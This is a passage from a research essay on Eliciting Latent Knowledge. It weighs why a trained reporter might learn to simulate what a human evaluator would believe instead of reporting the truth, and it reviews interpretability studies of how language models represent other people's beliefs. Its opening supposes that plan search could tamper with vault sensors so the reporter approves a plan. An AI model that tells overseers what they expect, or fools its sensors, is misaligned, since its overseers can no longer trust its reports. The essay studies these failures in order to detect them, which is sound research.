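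Training could teach this shortcut even if every label is correct. In the training cases, whatever the human believes about the diamond is true, so a reporter that stops early because the human will believe the diamond is safe gives the correct answer with less computation. Even if this happens only occasionally, it reduces the reporter's average computation. Once the vault is running, the search for a good plan may itself settle on this kind of tampering, even without a robber, because the tampering leads the reporter to approve the plan.

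Checking whether the reporter depends on the predicted video would also not detect the human simulator in the robber case. This reporter relies on a conclusion about what the human will believe, which is reached partway through the computation, and it never reads the finished video.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from its early 2022 contest for solutions, describe several related proposals with a similar problem. These proposals limit which of the predictor's activations the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read as it goes along, it may need fewer activations to work out what the human will believe than to work out what is true, as in the robber case.

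Developers could fix the choice in advance, but then the reporter might be unable to answer most questions. A predictor that keeps a running list of facts, for example, might store the diamond's location in a different place each time. Developers could also give each of many reporters a random selection of activations, and hope that some selections are enough for translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations, because almost any selection large enough for translation will then also be enough for simulation.

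### Can the direct translator reuse something too?

The translator reuses part of the predictor, just as the simulator does, because it starts from the predictor's model of the facts. The argument from reuse counts this advantage only for the simulator, so it needs another premise, that the predictor's model of the human is easier to reuse than its model of the facts.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, examined this premise in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). Hubinger compares two question-answering systems that share a model of the world, W, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. They differ only in the last step:

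- f⁺ translates the question into the system's internal language, finds the answer there, and translates it back.
- f⁻ searches for a conclusion of the form "the human gives answer A to question Q", and outputs A.

Only f⁺ has to connect words to the world. For f⁻, the question is just a string of characters that a human will read. If C is the number of bits needed to specify a step once W is available, honest answering is at least as simple when

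C(f⁺ | W) ≤ C(f⁻ | W)

Without W, Hubinger expects f⁺ to be longer, because it has to spell out how natural language relates to the internal language. But if W includes people, it should already contain a lot of information about how they use words, which f⁺ could reuse. Hubinger says this would "maybe" be enough to close the gap, and calls that very plausible.

With the same invented numbers, suppose that reusing this information reduces the bits needed for translation from 10,000 to 1,000. The two reporters are then equally simple, and any larger reduction makes the direct translator simpler.

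Hubinger gives two cases in which reuse would not work. If W models people as networks of neurons, it may contain no convenient record of what words mean. If W models how people reason in words, it will include their mistakes, and the simplest way to copy their understanding of language would copy the mistakes too. The resulting f⁺ would behave just like f⁻. For the rest of the post, Hubinger assumes that reuse doesn't close the gap, in order to look for other solutions.

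Christiano and colleagues were quite sceptical that people inside the predictor would make ELK easier, but their reply concerns a different way to exploit those people, which builds on another proposed penalty. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, whereas a direct translator works only if the predictor's internal states have the right meanings. We can therefore infer a lot about the predictor from a translator that works. Training could reward this by penalising reporters that are compatible with many different predictors. The bits used to describe the translator would then also help to specify the predictor.

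This approach fails if the predictor is simple to describe, for instance if it applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms, because the translator then has little to help specify. Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator gains no advantage even if predicting scenes with people requires a more complex predictor that models human psychology. Both reporters capture how humans answer questions, so both are equally good at helping to specify the human part of the predictor. The simulator is still shorter, and the translator would have to make up the difference by helping to specify other parts of the predictor. They expect other ways of exploiting the overlap to amount to "treading water" too, though they do not consider the matter completely settled.

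This reply shows that the people inside the predictor give the translator no advantage over the simulator when both reporters help equally to specify those people. It does not refute Hubinger's suggestion that the same people may contain a ready-made dictionary, which would make the translator itself shorter. Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator remains the shorter reporter, but that depends partly on how much of the dictionary the translator can use.

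The figure of 1,000 bits for the simulator may also be too low. A predictor that models robbers and guards does not necessarily model the person who will grade the reporter's answers. To reuse the predictor's model of people, the reporter has to specify whose belief to use and what that person will have seen. This could be easy if the predictor has a general model of an ordinary observer, and hard if it only tracks particular people in the scene. A description of the evaluator in the prompt, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, would supply much of the missing information. That method tries to reuse what the model has already learned about an ideal evaluator for a good purpose.

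How hard each reporter is to learn also depends on how the predictor stores a belief. Suppose it represents "the guard thinks the diamond is on the pedestal" with the same internal code for "on the pedestal" that it uses for the diamond's real location, much as Steele and colleagues found for cup colours in short stories. Both reporters then have to turn the same code into words, so that step is equally hard for both to learn, but the simulator also has to pick out the right person's belief.

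That kind of sharing seems most likely in a language model, which learned many of its concepts from human writing. Christiano and colleagues thought such models might mostly use human concepts, but might also do some thinking that is alien and has no short explanation. If the predictor represents the real vault in terms no human shares, but the guard's beliefs in the guard's own terms, the beliefs will be much easier to put into words than the facts.

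## How does a language model record who believes what?

Large language models tested on short stories seem to store a claim with tags for the person and the object it concerns. When asked a question, the models use the tags to find the right claim. A reporter that could use the same tags would not have to work out a person's belief from scratch.

Probes show that an attributed belief is present in the model's activations, and interventions show that the model uses it.

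### Decoding the barista's belief

Zhu and colleagues looked for representations of the beliefs of Noor and similar characters in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their stories came from BigToM, a benchmark that GPT-4 wrote from templates. They trained two probes on each attention head's output at the end of each story and statement, one using the oracle's labels and the other using the protagonist's.

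Many heads tracked the oracle's labels, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data, where guessing would give 50%. Most heads did no better than guessing on the protagonist's labels, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% in the main experiment. The best of these averaged 78.3% over the 100 splits.

A probe that read only whether the statement was true would fail whenever Noor misses the swap, since her label is then the opposite of the oracle's. The best head for the protagonist scored 80.7% on stories where the character notices the change and 76.2% where the character doesn't, so it must have carried something other than whether the statement was true.

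The model could still have represented two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, without combining them into her belief. A linear probe given only those two facts could reach at most 75% accuracy, because they produce four equally common cases and no weighted sum of the facts sorts more than three correctly. Zhu and colleagues' ten best heads all beat that limit, by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The model therefore seems to do some of the combining itself, though the margin is small.

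### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the model's answers would follow. They picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one while the model wrote its answer:

new output = old output + α × s × d

Here d is a direction, s is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. One of the several directions tested makes a statement look true to the protagonist and false to the oracle. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on questions about what the protagonist believes. The last column counts a scenario only if the model answered correctly both when the protagonist saw the change and when the protagonist missed it.

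| Direction | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| true to the protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| false to the oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| true to the protagonist, false to the oracle | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so simply disturbing these heads doesn't explain the improvement. Pushing towards the protagonist's belief alone didn't help either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the oracle's view was too strong.

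The last column matters most. A shift that only made the model prefer outdated answers would raise accuracy when the character misses the change and lower it when the character sees it, without raising the share of scenarios in which both answers are correct. Something like this seems to have happened in DeepSeek-7B, the other model tested. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change, but it got both answers right in only 38% of scenarios, compared with 37% before the shift and 40% with a random direction. The evidence that the model uses a representation of the character's belief is therefore much stronger for Mistral than for DeepSeek.

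The direction also worked on ToMi, a benchmark whose stories are quite different from BigToM's. It raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction gave 63.3%. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, so the direction did not make the model better at tests in general.

### Model size, training and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, extended the probing to 12 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using the residual stream instead of single attention heads. Even in the smallest model, probes predicted the oracle's labels with 95% accuracy. They were less accurate on the protagonist's labels, at about 60% for Pythia-12B and 80% for Llama-2-13B. Accuracy rose with model size and was low in the early layers of every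 model.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in small models. The chat version of Llama-2-7B, trained on human feedback, beat the base version by up to 29 percentage points. Fine-tuning on instructions improved Pythia-6.9B by up to 26 points. Training a raw model to be an assistant may therefore make other people's beliefs easier to decode from it, and presumably easier for a reporter to use.

Probes for the protagonist's belief were also sensitive to wording. Their accuracy generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues added ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. It also fell when they specified that the statement being judged referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Stating the character's initial belief outright raised accuracy. Accuracy on the oracle's labels stayed at about 95% or higher in every case, so a change in phrasing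 is much more likely to break a probe for a character's belief than a probe for the facts of the story.

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might memorise its training stories. To check this, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to their main directions of variation and trained new probes on those. The new probes kept most of the accuracy with less than a tenth as many weights. A later version of the work, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added control tasks to rule out other confounds.

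They also found a way to steer without a probe. For each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between answers that show the wanted behaviour and answers that do not:

v = average of [a(prompt, wanted answer) − a(prompt, unwanted answer)]

Bortoletto and colleagues then added a multiple of v as the model answered. On the hardest task, which asks what a character believes given what the character does, this raised the share of scenarios in which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 31% to 87%. They interpret v as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. But adding v also raised accuracy from 72% to 97% on stories in which the character's belief is true, where the model could answer by reporting the facts. So v may partly encode giving a correct answer, regardless of whose perspective the question is about.

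### How a model keeps two people apart

None of this explains how a model keeps Noor's belief separate from her coworker's. When a text gives one fact about each of two people, the model has to record both facts and which person each belongs to. Researchers call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using passages that said, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where Alice or Bob lives.

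Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both members:

activations at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(0)  
activations at "France" = g(France) + c(0)

The vectors f and g encode the name and the country, while b(0) and c(0) encode the first tag in the forms used for people and countries, respectively. "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the second tag, as b(1) and c(1). The model works out where Bob lives by finding the country whose tag matches his.

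To test this, they estimated the difference between the two country tags from 500 samples. They added it to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second, which swapped the tags without changing the countries. LLaMA-30B then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, and its accuracy on the original passage fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets made them match again and restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

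The tags work across tasks to some extent. In passages about three people, the model was 88% accurate with tags estimated from the capitals task and 71% accurate with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, about the level of guessing. The interventions also worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism, so models don't always use binding IDs. When they do, a probe could use the tags to read out a whole proposition, such as "Bob lives in Bangkok", instead of separate words.

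*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified an important part of these tags, a small subspace that encodes whether an entity or attribute comes first, second or third in the text. Changing that subspace changes which attribute the model assigns to which entity. This information, called an ordering ID, differs from a word's exact position. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position signals so that the two names exchanged places, the answers hardly changed.

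### From a question to an answer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses ordering IDs to answer questions about belief. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt's instructions include answering "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

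The model assigns an ordering ID to each character, object and state (the drink in the container). Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.

It then uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token beside some information that may be useful later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. The pointer supplies an attention head's query q and the address supplies the key k, so the head's weight on the earlier token is proportional to

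exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the two vectors. If the pointer matches the address, q·k is large and the head copies the payload to the later token.

Two lookbacks answer the question about Carla:

1. **Binding lookback.** While processing the story, the model places the IDs "second character" and "second object" at the word "coffee", beside that word's own ID, "second state". When it reaches the question, it brings the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. They match the address at "coffee", so attention retrieves "second state".
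2. **Answer lookback.** The last token now holds "second state", which serves as a new pointer. It matches the ID at the word "coffee", and attention retrieves the word itself.

The model has to process the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that leaving addresses beside potentially useful information is more practical than answering every possible question in advance. If so, the model may have no finished record that Carla believes the cup contains coffee until the text requires one. That might help explain why Zhu and colleagues, whose prompts included no question about the protagonist, found the protagonist's belief much harder to decode than the truth.

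### An answer that neither run gave

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on these stories, and only three scored above 80% both with and without information about who could see whom. The researchers did most of their work on one of the three, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 95% without that information and 92% with it. Each intervention used 80 pairs of stories, chosen from those the model answered correctly.

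The most telling experiment uses two versions of the restaurant story. In the original, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee, so the answer to the question about Carla's cup is coffee. In the other version, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink, so the answer is tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the run on the second version into the run on the original, one layer at a time.

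If the last token already held the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should follow that pointer in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both versions. When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56.

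A loose association between Carla and coffee wouldn't predict "beer" here, and neither would a general disruption of the model. The effect also survived when the researchers replaced only a small part of the activations:

h_new = P·h_c + (I − P)·h_o

In this formula, h_o comes from the original run and h_c from the other run. The matrix P selects a subspace, and I − P keeps everything outside it. They found the subspace by training a filter on 80 examples and used another 80 for validation.

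In one of the patches that tested the binding lookback, the second story had the original's two sentences in reverse order. The researchers copied the activations of "beer" and "coffee" from that story to the same words in the original. This reversed the words' IDs without changing the words, and doing it at layers 33 to 38 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and containers. When they let the rest of the model update normally, the address and the pointer changed together, so they still matched and the answer mostly stayed the same. When they froze the activations at the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the model answered with the other drink. This is strong evidence that the model uses two copies of the IDs, which have to match.

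### When one character watches another

A third lookback handles what characters can see. Suppose we add to the story that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob now knows the cup contains coffee, while Carla still doesn't know what is in the bottle.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a visibility ID at the sentence stating who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. This mechanism, called a visibility lookback, retrieves information about the observed character. If Bob can see Carla, the model can then use Carla's action to answer a question about Bob.

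They tested this by patching activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23, while patching the question did so after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did, as one would expect if the model was still matching an address to a pointer.

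| Information | Where it is | Layers in which patching works |
|---|---|---|
| visibility ID | visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| character and object IDs | characters and containers | 20–34 |
| binding address and payload | drinks | 33–38 |
| result of the visibility lookback | question | after 31 |
| answer pointer | last token | 34–52 |
| answer | last token | after 56 |

Prakash and colleagues are less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. They suspect it is Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model find her drink when the question is about Bob. Their results from blocking attention between sentences fit this idea, but they could not settle the question using stories with only two characters. When they added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models reliably solved the version with visibility.

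The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs, because nobody changes the contents of a container after someone else has filled it. Every character has either a true belief about the contents or no belief, so when the correct answer to a question about belief is a drink, that drink is really in the container. The stories can show how a model finds the right drink for the right person, but not how it separates a false belief from the facts.

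Prakash and colleagues partly filled this gap with BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct again held a pointer to the answer in layers 33 to 51 and the retrieved answer after layer 59. Patching the visibility information also had much the same effects as before. But BigToM's stories are hard to edit one detail at a time, so the researchers could not repeat all the experiments, and they call the evidence preliminary. The subspaces also differed significantly from those in the restaurant stories. Monitoring one fixed subspace for a pointer to a person's belief, as a way to detect a human simulator, might therefore miss the same mechanism in a different kind of text.

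Steele and colleagues found that when a text stated someone's belief outright, the belief reached the same internal location as one the model had to infer, but without a lookback. Lookbacks may therefore be only one way a model fills in an attributed belief, used when it has to infer the belief from what someone did or saw.

### Other models and longer texts

Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same sequence of lookbacks, though they lacked the computing power to search for the subspaces. In Qwen, the binding and answer lookbacks also worked for stories with three characters who could not see one another.

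Ordering IDs become less reliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks, using statements such as "Ann loves pie" followed by questions such as "Who loves pie?" As the number of pairs grew, finding the answer by its position became noisy, especially in the middle of the list. The models compensated with two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains "pie" and returns the name bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from "Ann" and leads directly back to it.

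Patching can distinguish these mechanisms. A reflexive pointer fails in a text that doesn't contain the word it refers to, while an ordering ID retrieves whatever holds the same place in the new text. The answer "beer" in the restaurant experiment fits the ordering ID. In a long document with dozens of people, a model might rely more on the other mechanisms, so searching only for ordering IDs could miss how it retrieves someone's belief.

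*Mechanist* (2026) identifies two separable groups of attention heads, labelled PB and AB, that handle two belief states. Failures to coordinate them resembled two errors known from human psychology: egocentric interference, in which a person's own knowledge distorts their judgment of what someone else believes, and altercentric interference, in which someone else's perspective distorts the person's own judgment. The second is close to the error that a human simulator makes systematically.

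Adjusting these heads while the model ran could steer it towards the belief state that a question required. This worked more reliably than a hint in the prompt and turned only 1.1% to 1.4% of correct answers into wrong ones. The mechanism emerged gradually during training, which suggests that models learn it in pretraining and don't just construct it in response to a prompt. A predictor trained on human text might therefore have such heads before anyone trains a reporter.

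### Could it all be shortcuts?

Models might pass these tests by exploiting patterns in the wording, for example by favouring whichever location the story mentions last. Trott and colleagues controlled for this by mentioning both locations twice and varying which came first and last. The 14 models whose responses depended on whether John was present therefore can't have relied only on the order or number of mentions.

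Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". Perhaps models learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief. That association could improve a model's score on false-belief stories even if the model kept no record of what John saw.

Several experiments on models' internals make it less likely that the models rely on a simple shortcut. Zhu and colleagues traced their most effective direction back to the words in the story and found that it depended mainly on what the character wanted and first did, what then changed, and whether the character noticed. Prakash and colleagues could vary each character, container and drink independently, and their account correctly predicted the unusual answer "beer". *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) separates questions that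 a shortcut can solve from questions that resist shortcuts, and applies attention blocking and activation patching to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B.

A lookback could still be a kind of shortcut. In the simplest restaurant stories, the model only has to find the drink that appears in the same sentence as the right person and container, which hardly requires an understanding of minds. The visibility lookback is better evidence that the model tracks beliefs, because it changes what the model attributes to Bob depending on what he could see. But it is the least understood of the three lookbacks, and the prompt told the model that seeing an action produces a belief.

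For ELK, how far the mechanism extends matters much more than whether it counts as understanding, because even a crude method of working out what a person would say could help a human simulator. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching shows a causal contribution under a particular setup, not a complete account of a model's algorithm. Here the setup consists mostly of short stories built from templates, and the ordering IDs belong to characters named in the text. None of these experiments tested whether a model can track the beliefs of someone the text never mentions, such as the person who judges the SmartVault's footage.

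## What marks a value as believed rather than true?

Suppose a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red. A capable language model answers "blue" to a question about Anna's belief and "red" to a question about the cup. It might do this by storing "blue" marked as a belief, or by storing both colours in the same unmarked form and selecting one when it reaches the question.

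Steele and colleagues found evidence for the second arrangement in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2). Each colour occupies a value slot, a small subspace of activations that holds a value without marking it as believed or real. A router, another small subspace at the end of the question, selects which colour the model reads out.

### Finding a subspace by swapping

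Both parts came out of a search method called distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced. The method deals with the problem that a network may spread one piece of information over several neurons. Their running example is a tiny network that reports whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1) or not. Each of its two neurons mixes the inputs:

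neuron 1 = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂  
neuron 2 = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The network answers yes if the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) and copy in neuron 1 from a run on (1, 1). The first input should now count as true, but the sum is only 1.54 and the network still answers no. If we instead rotate the pair of activations by 20 degrees before copying, each coordinate holds exactly one input. Copying in the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the network answers yes.

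Nobody knows the right rotation in a large model, so researchers search for it with gradient descent. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust only the few directions to be swapped, until copying them from another text reliably produces the answer that text calls for. They then test the swap on texts not used in the search.

To see whether two kinds of question depend on the same subspace, they fit a subspace to one kind and apply it to the other:

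transfer = (effect on the other kind − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on its own kind − effect of a random subspace)

In a made-up example, a subspace changes 100% of answers to its own kind of question and 82% of answers to the other kind, while a random subspace changes 10% of either. Transfer is then 0.8.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state Anna's belief outright, or it can leave the reader to infer it by describing how one person paints the cup in front of her and another paints it a different colour out of her sight. Steele and colleagues fitted one subspace to each kind of text and tested it on the other, with 72 held-out texts per model. In base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, and the two subspaces shared about three directions. These models therefore seem to represent stated and inferred beliefs in the same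 place.

Fine-tuning made transfer between stated and inferred beliefs less even in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The subspace for inferred beliefs still controlled stated ones well (0.89), but transfer in the opposite direction fell to 0.47. The fine-tuned OLMo-2 showed no such imbalance, so this may be specific to Qwen.

Inferred and stated beliefs reach the slot differently. When the researchers changed which painter Anna could see, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of texts in all the models tested. When they added the same information about visibility to texts that stated a belief, the answer stayed the same in all 200 texts for Qwen and 95% of 200 for Mistral. An inferred belief therefore needs an extra step, a lookback to what Anna saw. The researchers established this step by changing the text and did not trace it to particular attention heads.

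They also set the two kinds of evidence against each other in a behavioural test of GPT-4o mini on 80 texts. Each text first stated Anna's belief about the colour of a cup, and then someone repainted it. If Anna could see the repainting, the model usually switched to the new colour when reporting her belief (91%). If she couldn't, it usually kept the old one (84%). When the text restated her original belief after a repainting that she saw, the model always went back to the original colour. A human simulator would need a similar ability to update its estimate of the evaluator's belief as new footage arrives.

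### The same slot for beliefs and facts

The main experiment used texts that gave both a cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it to be. A subspace fitted to questions about Anna's belief changed answers about the real colour 89% to 95% as strongly as it changed answers about her belief. A subspace fitted to questions about the real colour also changed answers about her belief, while a random subspace had almost no effect. Each comparison used 96 held-out texts.

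The result held at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. It also held when the texts described materials instead of colours, with transfer of 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B. So the slot doesn't seem to be specific to colours or to one stage of processing.

The activations at the word "blue" still contain some trace of where it came from. A linear probe on the full activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly separated believed colours from real ones in layers 1 to 28. However, this trace lies outside the few directions that control the answer.

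This suggests a limit on what probes can show about a reporter, though the experiments did not involve one. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor stores the diamond's location in a similar slot. A probe that reads only the slot might find "on the pedestal", but it could not distinguish the diamond's real location from the guard's belief about it. The "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron that Christiano and colleagues worried about might not exist separately, since the same directions could hold both the real location and the believed one.

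A probe on the full activations might do better if those activations contain a similar trace. But it would show only where each value came from, not which value the reporter uses. A test for a human simulator would therefore have to examine how the reporter selects a value.

### Routers at the question

To find out what makes the model choose the believed colour over the real one, the researchers took activations from a second text about a different object in a different colour, such as one saying that someone believes a bowl is green. They copied a small part of these activations into the last token of a question about Anna's cup, which the model would otherwise have answered with the real colour, red. If the copied part carried a colour, the model should answer "green". If it carried only an instruction to use the belief, the model should answer "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup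 to be.

Steele and colleagues used 90 held-out texts per model. The models answered "blue" every time and never "green". Copying from a text about a real colour did the opposite, always turning "blue" into "red". The mismatched colours make this a strong test, because a subspace that only pushed a particular colour into the answer would have failed it.

The routers for belief and reality are also largely separate. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that a subspace works as well on the other kind of question as on its own kind.

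| Transfer between belief and reality | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Router (highest value) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Success in swap tests alone is weak evidence, as *Test, then Route* (2026) also points out, so the researchers removed the routers from ordinary runs, with nothing copied in from another text. OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to 0% without the belief router, and its accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2.2% without the reality router. The answers moved towards the competing colour. Removing a router from the wrong position, or removing a random subspace, changed almost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 60% to 0% on belief questions and from 77% to 2% on reality questions.

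In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a belief router fitted to the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it did not depend on that word either.

In one control, the researchers copied the belief signal into a question that was already about belief. This should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer, which they attribute to the copied activations differing slightly from those the model normally produces. In Mistral, the control did hardly better than a random subspace, so it was uninformative. The evidence from Qwen2.5-14B is firmer than that from the 7B Qwen models, because the 14B model answered accurately enough for the slot analysis on all five samples of texts, while the 7B models did so on only one.

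In the cup stories, there is no evident reason why a reporter would find the human's view easier to look up than the facts, because each has its own small router. The facts may even be easier to look up, since a question that mentions neither Anna's belief nor reality gets the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. This is an inference from how trained models answer, and nobody has measured which router a new reporter would learn to use first. The stories also leave out the difficulty that may matter most for ELK, which is translating what the model knows into human terms, because "red" needs no translation.

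The predictor may also need to represent beliefs about beliefs, for example if a thief plans around what the guard will think. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace fitted to Anna's belief also controlled what someone else thinks she believes, with a transfer of 0.90 in that direction and 1.00 in the other. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own router. Each result comes from a single model.

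### Between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Smaller models don't handle the painted-cup stories reliably. Qwen2.5-3B tended to choose the most recently mentioned colour, Pythia-2.8B relied entirely on recency, and Falcon3-3B was inconsistent. Models from three families at 7 billion parameters solved the task whichever painter came first.

Prompting explains part of this change. After four worked examples, a 3B model reached 87% on stories where it had to infer a belief from what Anna saw, regardless of the order of events. On texts where the believed and real colours conflicted, examples raised a 7B base model to 95%, but the same examples taught the 3B model only a strategy that depended on word order. Keeping a belief separate from a conflicting fact seems harder for a model than inferring the belief.

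Training as an assistant seems to matter less. The slot found in the fine-tuned 7B model matched the base model's about as closely as slots from repeated searches in one model matched each other. Steele and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes which answers a prompt brings out, not how the model represents the colours.

### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

A text may give an object two colours for reasons other than belief. A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, or blue today and green yesterday. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether models use separate machinery for each case. They fitted a subspace at the question for one kind of context, such as "if things were different", and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings, past states and possibilities.

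On the same scale from 0 to 1, transfer averaged 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B, 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, so Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B passed only narrowly. Each comparison used 160 held-out texts and three runs of the search. A subspace fitted to the past, without any future-tense examples, still changed 81% to 90% of future-tense answers, while a random subspace changed about 30%. Subspaces fitted to paintings transferred least well.

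Belief was no more separate from the other contexts than those contexts were from one another. The router may therefore carry a general signal to use a value that differs from reality. These models were all small enough to have trouble with the painted-cup stories, so we can't assume the larger models' belief router is equally general.

If it is, an active router would be ambiguous evidence of a human simulator. The reporter might be giving the guard's belief, or only describing what the camera shows. The false-belief task and the Polaroid task separate these two things in children. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two contexts such as a belief and a painting can be told apart, but they did find finer distinctions in compound contexts. "Alice used to believe" and "Alice believes" shared a slot but had separate routers, with no transfer between them. Their experiments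 do not compare two people's beliefs about the same cup, which is closer to what a detector would need to pick out the evaluator.

A further experiment tested how Qwen2.5-3B uses a colour after reading it. A sorting rule assigned blue and green objects to one person and red and brown objects to another. Intervening on a subspace fitted to questions about the colour changed the reported colour in every held-out text, but never changed who received the object. Intervening on a different subspace changed the recipient every time and the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the first subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of texts.

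The value a model reports can thus differ from the value it uses in its reasoning. For ELK, this suggests that the trainers would want to know not only that the predictor contains an accurate value, but also that it relies on that value when it forecasts what will happen in the vault.

### Heads that repeat a belief and heads that resist it

The belief heads in *Mechanist* point to another possible division between belief and fact. A system of AI agents designed and ran these experiments, which use facts that the models learned in training. It tested each model with three kinds of prompt:

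| Test | Shortened example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | The 2026 World Cup final is in … | New Jersey |
| Personal belief | James believes the final is in Los Angeles. In reality, it is in … | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes the final is in Los Angeles. James thinks it is in … | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" here means the model's own view, not James's. A model passed an item if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score 50%.

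In Pythia-1B, turning off one attention head in an early layer cut accuracy on attributed beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on personal beliefs stayed at 71%. Turning off three later heads cut accuracy on personal beliefs from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on attributed beliefs to 100%. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed in either case, and turning off random heads had little effect.

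A score of 21% is well below chance. Without the three heads, the model usually reported James's belief as fact, which is the kind of error a human simulator makes.

The two abilities appeared at different times during pretraining. Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout its 143,000-step pretraining. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B already did well on attributed beliefs, but its accuracy on personal beliefs rose later and more gradually. In both cases, turning off the relevant heads did more damage as the ability grew.

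However, the test of attributed belief has a serious weakness. Its prompt mentions only Los Angeles, so a model can pass by copying the only city in the prompt, without representing what James thinks. Copying would also explain why this ability appears so early, and why it improves when other heads stop promoting the fact. The cup texts are harder to pass this way because they contain both colours. The early head may therefore have little to do with belief.

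The other three heads are more interesting for ELK because they seem to stop a false claim in the prompt from replacing what the model has learned. But they too might suppress copying in general, whether or not the claim is somebody's belief. Larger models also spread this ability across more heads, so researchers would have to turn off 25 heads in Pythia-2.8B or OLMo-7B, instead of three, to remove it.

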